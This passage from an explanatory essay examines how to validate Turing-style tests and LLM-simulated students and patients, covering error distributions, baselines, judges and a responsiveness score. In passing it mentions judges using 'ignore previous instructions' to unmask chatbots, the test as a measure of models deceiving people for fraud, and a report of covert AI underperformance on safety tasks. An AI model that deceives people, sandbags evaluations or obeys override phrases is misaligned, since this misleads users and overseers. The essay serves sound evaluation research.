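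But a programmer who knows the first pupil's rule can write it in a few lines of code. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) traces this approach back to early diagnostic models of faulty procedures, or "bugs", and mentions a modern library that stores known misconceptions as procedures a computer can run. Such a program would reproduce the pupil's subtraction perfectly without being able to subtract. Its success would show that somebody had correctly identified the pupil's error, which is what a teacher needs, but it would not be evidence of intelligence.

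### Whether simulated students make real students' mistakes

In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write short programs, each with one logical error a beginner might make. Two of the researchers then judged 205 programs by real students and 196 by Claude Sonnet 4 without knowing which was which. They mistook 164 of the 196 simulated programs (84 percent) for human work.

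The researchers do not report how often they took the real programs for human work, so their sensitivity is unknown. They rated the simulated errors as more plausible than the real ones (4.27 versus 3.78 on a 5-point scale), which suggests they were mistaken about what beginners' errors look like.

The kinds of error were clearly different.

| Main fault in the program | Real students | Claude Sonnet 4 |
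|---|---|---|
| Wrong condition, such as a faulty "if" | 24.9% | 46.4% |
| Off by one, or a missed special case | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Misunderstood the problem | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| Wrong use of a built-in function | 9.3% | 5.6% |
| Variable used where it isn't available | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| Other named faults | 5.4% | 1.0% |
| No single named fault | 28.3% | 7.1% |

A judge with this table could identify most of the simulated programs by answering "machine" for the first three kinds of error and "human" for the rest. This rule would be right for about 85 percent of the simulated programs and 48 percent of the real ones, or 67 percent overall if there were equal numbers of each. Judges who see one program at a time cannot discover the rule, because some student might make any of the kinds of error in the table.

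Real students often made several mistakes at once or chose an approach that could not work. Keramati and colleagues had told the models to make exactly one mistake, which explains part of the difference. They describe the result as an "idealized novice", useful for practice with one misconception at a time but less faithful to real students' work. The simulated heart attacks that cardiologists found easy to diagnose may have been idealized in the same way.

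*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) extends this kind of comparison to simulated users. It sorts real and simulated behavior into clusters and checks how common each cluster is in the two groups.

A stricter test is whether a simulated student makes the same mistake as a particular real one. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) used online conversations in which human tutors helped middle school students with mathematics. They gave a language model the conversation up to some point and had it write the student's next message. Three people who had taught or tutored mathematics compared some of these messages with what the students had actually written.

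When the real student made a mistake, GPT-4.1 with a simple instruction to act like a student made the same mistake 4 percent of the time. A much smaller model trained on real conversations did so 6 percent of the time. Prompted models mostly gave correct answers and wrote too carefully. When a tutor asked whether one student was happy to enter an answer, the student typed "yes", while a prompted model thanked the tutor, named the answer and used proper punctuation.

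We don't know how high these percentages could be, because students are partly unpredictable and the researchers did not ask experienced teachers to guess the next mistake. But unpredictability explains only part of the low percentages. In another condition, GPT-4.1 received a summary of the conversation that revealed how the student would behave, including some of the errors, and it still made the same mistake as the student only 24 percent of the time.

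Judges are easier to satisfy when they only have to pick the most natural reply. In *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning based AI tutor for Socratic Interdisciplinary Instruction* (2025), four education experts saw three replies to the same tutor, one from a real student and two from different simulators. They picked the real student's reply as the most authentic 42.1 percent of the time, while guessing would be right 33 percent of the time. Unusually, the test included both real students and a second simulator as a baseline. But single replies cannot show whether a simulated student would repeat a mistake on a similar problem.

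### How simulated students respond to correction

A misconception affects how a student learns as well as what the student gets wrong. Do and colleagues tested this by giving language models a problem and a student's wrong answer, then asking them to continue as the student after one of three kinds of feedback: an explanation of the student's real misconception, an explanation of a different one, or a bare statement that the answer was wrong. For example, a student who doesn't know how to borrow in subtraction and hears only an explanation of place value should usually stay wrong or ask a question.

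The researchers measured how often the simulated student switched to the right answer after each kind of feedback, and combined the results as

score = T − (M + G)/2

where T is the rate after relevant feedback, M the rate after feedback about the wrong misconception and G the rate after the bare statement. A student who switched only after relevant feedback would score 1, and one who switched equally often whatever the feedback would score 0. These are some of the results for arithmetic problems.

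| Model | Relevant feedback | Wrong misconception | "Incorrect" only | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

The models seem to have treated any correction as a signal to solve the problem properly. Those that were better at solving problems without help scored lower on simulation. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call this the competence paradox in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*. They argue that a model trained to be broadly capable cannot "unknow" what it knows when it has to act like someone who knows only part of a subject.

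One objection is that Do and colleagues told the models only the wrong answer, not the misconception that produced it, and a model cannot keep to a misconception it has never worked out. The researchers therefore had the models explain the wrong answer before receiving any feedback. Several of the stronger models gave an explanation that fitted the misconception well, then abandoned it as soon as they were corrected.

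A more serious weakness is that no real students took part. The score assumes that a student with a misconception will stay wrong unless the feedback addresses it, but some students who are told only that 63 is wrong will check their work and find 57. Real students' average score is therefore probably below 1, but researchers would have to give them the same three kinds of feedback to find out how far below. The average is unlikely to be as low as 0.02, because then a relevant explanation would hardly help more than an irrelevant one.

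Training can make the models more selective. Do and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on examples of students who changed their answer only after relevant feedback, and its score on arithmetic problems rose by 0.555. In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, Ross and Andreas (2025) trained models on wrong answers paired with misconceptions that would produce them, and the models got better at giving the wrong answer that fits a particular misconception. So a capable model can learn to imitate a specific limitation better than it does from a prompt alone. But another language model wrote the examples for Qwen3-4B, so Qwen3-4B learned to behave like an imagined student, and the researchers did not check how closely its reactions match a real student's.

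## How to design an evaluation that a trivial imitator would fail

In Do and colleagues' experiment, a simulated student that ignored the content of every correction would have scored zero, no matter how natural its writing was. Researchers can add the same safeguard to tests with human judges. How much of it they need depends on what they want a pass to show.

### Start with the claim

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of claims about AI. Some concern a criterion, which researchers can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in an algebra textbook. Others concern a construct, such as mathematical reasoning. Solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad is reasonable evidence that a system can answer the textbook questions, but much weaker evidence of expert human reasoning, which also takes common sense and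 adaptability. The wider the gap between what researchers measured and what they claim, the more evidence they need. *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide to this approach for policymakers from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, also starts by identifying the exact claim.

Deceiving people in a short chat is a criterion in this sense. Jones and Bergen call the Turing test "a direct measure of a model's ability to deceive people" and also a measure of whether a system can stand in for a person unnoticed. A swindler with a chatbot can choose whichever character is easiest to play, so a test of these abilities should allow the same choice. A trivial program's pass is also valid. If its random remarks convince the judges that a person is typing, it can deceive those judges, whatever else it can't do.

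Even then, the claim should cover only what was tested. The test may understate the danger of fraud, because judges know that one of the two parties is a machine, whereas a fraud victim usually suspects nothing. It may also overstate the danger, because convincing strangers that one is human is easier than getting them to hand over a password.

| Claim | Is passing as an undemanding character direct evidence? | What else the claim needs |
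|---|---|---|
| Strangers take the model for a person in a five-minute chat | Yes | Enough games, with judges like the people concerned |
| The model could pose as a bank's customer | Partly | Bank staff as judges, with their usual security questions |
| The model follows what people say to it | No | A target who has to follow it too, and a baseline that can't |
| The model knows medicine | No | Medical questions with answers that doctors can mark |

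Evidence for two claims may not support the conclusion that seems to follow from them. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) examines what justifies combining such claims. For example, doctors may find a simulated patient realistic, and students may learn from realistic patients, but this simulated patient might still teach them nothing. The doctors may have judged its realism by its tone of voice, while students need informative answers.

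### What the guidance on benchmarks covers

Most of the recent advice on validity in AI evaluation is about benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for comparing models. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53 percent of the articles gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The paper's eight recommendations are to define the phenomenon, measure only that, choose representative tasks, acknowledge the limits of reused data, check whether models saw the answers in training, use statistics, analyze errors, and justify the benchmark's validity.

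Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI researchers tend to jump from a vague concept straight to a way of measuring it. They recommend first writing down what the concept covers and how it shows itself, so that people without technical training can help debate its meaning. Researchers should build the measuring instrument only after that, and then check it for seven kinds of validity, including convergent and discriminant validity.

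Researchers can apply this advice to tests with human judges if they adapt it. Salaudeen and colleagues count user studies and expert assessments as measuring instruments, though their main example is a set of multiple-choice science questions. Wallach and colleagues discuss how to choose and train people who label text. Bean and colleagues found that 13 percent of the benchmarks in their review used human ratings at least in part. They advise describing who the raters are and reducing bias in recruiting and instructing them, but none of their eight recommendations deals with judges who are trying to tell a machine from a person.

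*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies Salaudeen and colleagues' framework to tests of whether AI agents might escape human control. It leaves out the comparison with an established standard because no such standard exists for the qualities it considers. Understanding has no established standard either, so a test of understanding has to rely on other comparisons, which the nine criteria below supply.

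### The target and the comparisons

An evaluation should use a target whose behavior requires the ability being tested. Otherwise, a program without that ability could pass even with a perfect judge. Researchers can easily check a target by recording interviews with real members of the target group, shuffling the answers so that each follows a different question, and showing judges the original and shuffled versions. If the judges can't tell which is shuffled, a program that ignores the questions has a good chance of passing.

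Sometimes the purpose of the test determines what the program must imitate. A medical school that wants a simulated patient with confused speech can't switch to someone harder to imitate, such as a physicist. It can focus the test on answers that depend on understanding, such as which of two tablets the patient took this morning. Or it can keep the whole interview and claim only that the program sounds like the patient.

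Trivial baselines should use the same persona as the system being tested. A baseline in a different character, like ELIZA's therapist among the teenagers, may fail because the character doesn't fit the setting. One baseline could print the persona's remarks at random, as RANDOM-PARRY did, and another could choose them by keyword. For benchmark tasks that require a strict answer format, Bean and colleagues similarly suggest testing models on the format alone, so that researchers don't mistake trouble with the format for trouble with the task. A Turing test needs a similar, separate check of the persona.

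Writing such a program may take a day or two, but each baseline needs as many games as the system under test. The larger risk is that the baseline will be poor, because researchers who hope their model will do well have little reason to write an excellent keyword program. A poor program's failure is weak evidence about the false-pass rate. Researchers could offer outsiders a prize for the simplest program that passes.

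An evaluation should include real members of the target group and members of a nearby group that judges should be able to tell apart from it. The results show how often real members pass and how readily judges accept people outside the target group. If doctors can't tell patients with depression from patients with anxiety in a typed interview, a program that passes as depressed may only be producing general unhappiness. Similarly, Wallach and colleagues suggest checking a measure of text that demeans social groups by trying it on text that is hostile but demeans no group.

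This criterion probably takes the most work to meet, because researchers must find patients, get their consent and protect their privacy. It can also mislead if the two groups overlap. Many people have both depression and anxiety, so a judge who confuses the two groups may be reading the interviews correctly. The nearby group should therefore differ in a way that experts agree a conversation will reveal.

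### The judges

Judges should be free to ask what they like, with enough time and a reason to try. A judge who can ask only polite questions on one topic may never ask the one that would expose the program. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) set no time limit. Each judge sat alone with a laptop for each player and stopped when ready to decide. Games lasted about 14 minutes on average, and the judges identified GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, in 36 of 37.

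The length of a game did not predict whether the judge was right, so the persona prompt may have mattered more than the extra time. Under that prompt, the model had to write formally, in up to two sentences, but with frequent grammatical errors. That is an odd way for a student to chat, and quite unlike the teenage persona that worked so well for GPT-4.5.

Temtsin and colleagues advise planning for about 23 minutes for each game with a computer. The roughly 270 games needed for a 10-point equivalence margin would then take 104 hours, compared with 23 hours at five minutes each. Every game also occupies both a judge and a human player. Colby and Hilf thought the logistics of having many experts conduct their own interviews "immense", and used transcripts instead.

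Paying participants can give them a reason to try. When Wellyanto and colleagues had friends impersonate one another, they paid the judge and the real target $5 each if the judge was right, and the impersonator $10 if the judge was wrong. This rewarded the real target for showing things that an impostor could not. But they also threatened to withhold the prize from anyone who asked personal questions unrelated to the topic, which limited what the judges could ask.

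Judges who earn money by catching machines will use any method that works, including checking punctuation and telling a player to ignore previous instructions. A capable system may then fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. To limit this, researchers could run both players' messages through a program that standardizes spelling and punctuation. They also have to limit the questioning when the human player is a patient, since it would be cruel to let a stranger cross-examine a frightened patient about whether they are real.

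An evaluation should ask judges for ratings on several scales as well as a verdict. RANDOM-PARRY's judges noticed its disordered replies but couldn't use them to reach a correct verdict, and only the ratings showed that they had noticed. Colby and Hilf thought a test should look for a model's strengths and weaknesses rather than try to prove the model right.

An evaluation based on ratings needs many judges. Colby and Hilf mailed RANDOM-PARRY's interviews to 200 psychiatrists and got only about 25 ratings on each scale. Using many scales also makes false positives more likely. With 12 independent scales and the usual 5 percent threshold, there is a 46 percent chance of finding at least one significant difference between two groups that are really the same. Researchers should name in advance the one or two scales that bear on their claim, such as how well the patient understands the interviewer.

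The raters also need to mean the same thing by "understands". Wallach and colleagues recommend written guidelines with examples and counterexamples, training, and a pilot study to find where raters disagree. They also note that the choice of raters matters. Specialists may recognize patterns others miss, people from the group concerned know that group from experience, and paid online workers cost least but may need more training.

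### Changing the question

Change the input, and check that the replies change as they should. A program that ignores the interviewer can look convincing in any single conversation, but its answers won't depend on what the question means. Consider three questions to a patient who hears voices:

- Did the voices start before you stopped the tablets?
- Did you stop the tablets before the voices started?
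- Were you still taking the tablets when the voices started?

A patient who follows the conversation and says yes to the first question should say no to the second and yes to the third. The first two questions contain nearly the same words, so a keyword program would probably give them the same answer. The first and third questions mean the same thing, but a program that answers at random would contradict itself on them as often as on the first and second, which differ in meaning.

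Researchers can turn this into a score:

responsiveness = M − W

M is the share of question pairs with different meanings that get different answers, and W is the share of pairs with the same meaning that get different answers. Someone who always follows the question and answers consistently scores 1. A program that picks answers at random and a program that never replies both score about 0, because M and W are equal for each. The sleeping woman would also score 0, as she should, because she isn't following the questions either.

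Measuring W matters for capable models too. In Bean and colleagues' medical experiment, two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but a language model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. For the same reason, Bean and colleagues' benchmark review recommends testing models on reworded questions.

This criterion requires scripted questions, so it has to be tested separately from sessions in which judges ask what they like. Real members of the target group must answer the same questions, since confused or tired people sometimes contradict themselves too. A patient may find it strange to hear nearly the same question twice, so researchers should ask the two versions on different days. The score is uninformative for evasive people. A suspicious patient who answers every question with "Why do you want to know?" scores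 0 even if he understands perfectly.

### Sample size, separate measures and records

Setting the equivalence margin and sample size before the first game stops a small experiment from producing a pass by default, and stops researchers from choosing a margin that suits their result. Jones and Bergen preregistered their hypotheses and acknowledged that a pass involves "confirming a null result", but did not require the result to fall within a margin.

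When each judge plays several games, the usual correction multiplies the sample by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of games per judge and ρ is the correlation between the results of two games by the same judge. With four games each and a correlation of 0.1, the 270 games become about 351. Nobody knows ρ before the experiment, so researchers must estimate it from a pilot or an earlier study.

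An evaluation should measure the ability separately from whether the system passes as human. If a system passes as a patient who follows the conversation but can't answer simple questions about what the doctor said, it probably passed because of something other than that ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) recommends using several benchmarks for each capability and checking their convergent and discriminant validity.

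The separate measure may be poor. In the medical experiment, some models scored over 80 percent on exam questions about an illness, but fewer than 20 percent of the people who consulted them about that illness got the answer right. The exam measured medical knowledge, but helping a patient also requires finding out the symptoms and explaining the answer clearly. Wallach and colleagues mention mathematics benchmarks on which models did better with numbers that appeared more often in their training data, though how often a number appears should have nothing to do with reasoning.

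A poor score is also weak evidence of inability, since models can underperform, as OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). Clinicians use performance validity tests to catch poor effort in people. Researchers could similarly include a few items that the model has solved easily elsewhere.

A report of the evaluation should state which persona the model played and which games the researchers excluded. A reader who doesn't know that the model played a bored teenager will overestimate what it did, and leaving out awkward games can turn a failure into a pass. Temtsin and colleagues report that they ran 42 games with the computer and excluded five, so readers can work out that the judges would still have been right in 36 of 42 games, or 86 percent, if they had been wrong in all five.

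*Evaluation Cards* (2026), which collected 730 recommendations from 52 studies of AI evaluation, found broad agreement that reporting is a weak point. Full reporting takes little effort but isn't always possible. Jones and Bergen published all their anonymized transcripts, which a hospital usually can't do with its patients' interviews. Wellyanto and colleagues published their prompt, but they had destroyed the private messages their system relied on, and the model they used is being retired, so nobody can repeat the experiment exactly. Publishing a persona also helps the next contestant write a program to exploit it, so researchers may want to withhold it until the test is over.

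### Tests that real people fail

A test can be so strict that people who have the ability fail it. Temtsin and colleagues also ran Turing's original game, in which a man imitates a woman. The women told the truth and tried to help the judges, but the judges picked them correctly in only 16 of 37 games (43 percent). In Wellyanto and colleagues' groups of friends, judges picked the real target in 17 of 30 rounds (57 percent). Neither result differs significantly from guessing. If passing had required judges to pick a player correctly 70 percent of the time, both the real women and the real friends would have failed.

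The machine can be judged against the human results, as Turing framed the game and as Temtsin and colleagues scored it. GPT-4-Turbo failed by a wide margin, because the judges were right in 97 percent of its games and only 43 percent of the men's. But this standard is easier for a machine to reach when the human players do poorly, so it doesn't protect against trivial imitators.

A strict test can still be useful if people treat a pass as good evidence of an ability and a failure as only weak evidence against it. Suppose that a test passes 30 percent of systems that have the ability and 2 percent of those that lack it, and that 20 percent of systems have it. A pass then raises the probability that a system has the ability from 20 to 79 percent, but a failure lowers it only to 15 percent. Researchers can find out whether their test is this strict by giving it to people and reporting how many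 pass.

### A simulated patient tested twice

The numbers in this example are invented. A teaching hospital has a program that plays a patient with psychosis, an illness that can involve hearing voices and confused speech. The hospital wants students to practice finding out what happened to the patient, so it claims that the program follows a doctor's questions about as well as real patients do.

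In the first test, 300 doctors each interview the program and a real patient by text for five minutes and then say which is the patient, and exactly 150 are right. The 90 percent confidence interval for their accuracy runs from 45 to 55 percent, well inside the 10-point margin the hospital set in advance. The program has passed a larger and better-planned test than most in the literature, and the hospital announces that the program converses like a patient.

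A critic points out that the doctors might accept almost any reply from a confused patient. The hospital repeats the test with 600 new doctors. Half of them interview the program, which again passes at 50 percent. The other half interview a control that prints randomly chosen replies from the program's earlier interviews. Those doctors correctly identify the patient 54 percent of the time, with an interval from 49 to 59 percent, so the control also passes.

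The likelihood ratio for one doctor's vote is 0.50/0.46, or about 1.09. That vote should raise a reader's estimate that the program followed the questions from 50 percent to only about 52 percent. The verdicts are almost no evidence for or against the hospital's claim.

The hospital therefore writes 100 pairs of questions that differ in meaning and 100 pairs that differ only in wording. The program and the control answer all of them. Twenty real patients divide the pairs among themselves and answer the two questions in each pair on different days. Two raters who don't know the source of the answers decide whether the answers in each pair differ in substance. A few months later, the hospital runs the same tests on a new version of the program.

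| | Doctors who picked it as the patient | Answers differed when the meaning changed (M) | Answers differed when only the wording changed (W) | Responsiveness (M − W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real patients | | 70% | 20% | 0.50 |
| Random replies | 46% | 85% | 85% | 0.00 |
| Original program | 50% | 38% | 30% | 0.08 |
| New version | 52% | 66% | 22% | 0.44 |

The control's answers change more often than any others when the meaning of a question changes, but they change just as often when the meaning stays the same. The original program scores 0.08 (95 percent confidence interval about −0.05 to 0.21), which is far below the patients' 0.50 and consistent with its answers not depending on the meaning of the questions at all.

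Doctors still can't tell the original program from a patient in five minutes, but the hospital has to withdraw its claim that the program follows questions as patients do. Students could use it to practice opening an interview or staying calm with a confused person, but not to practice finding out whether the voices or the missed tablets came first, because the answer would hardly depend on what they asked.

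The patients' score also shows that people with this illness do follow most questions, so the doctors in the first test could in principle have caught the program by checking whether its answers were consistent. They didn't, either because five minutes was too short or because they attributed the inconsistencies to the illness.

The new version does two points better with the doctors, a difference that could easily be luck, but its responsiveness rises from 0.08 to 0.44. The hospital would have missed this improvement if it had relied on the doctors' verdicts. The new version's score is 0.06 below the patients', and the 95 percent interval for that gap runs from about −0.11 to 0.23, so the hospital needs more question pairs before it can say the new version and the patients are equally responsive.

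It should also keep some of the pairs secret, as Bean and colleagues recommend for benchmark questions, because a programmer who had seen them could write a rule for each. Responsiveness doesn't show that the answers are medically right. A patient whose voices always start after a good night's sleep could be consistent and still teach students something false about psychosis, so the hospital would also have to compare the answers with real patients' histories.
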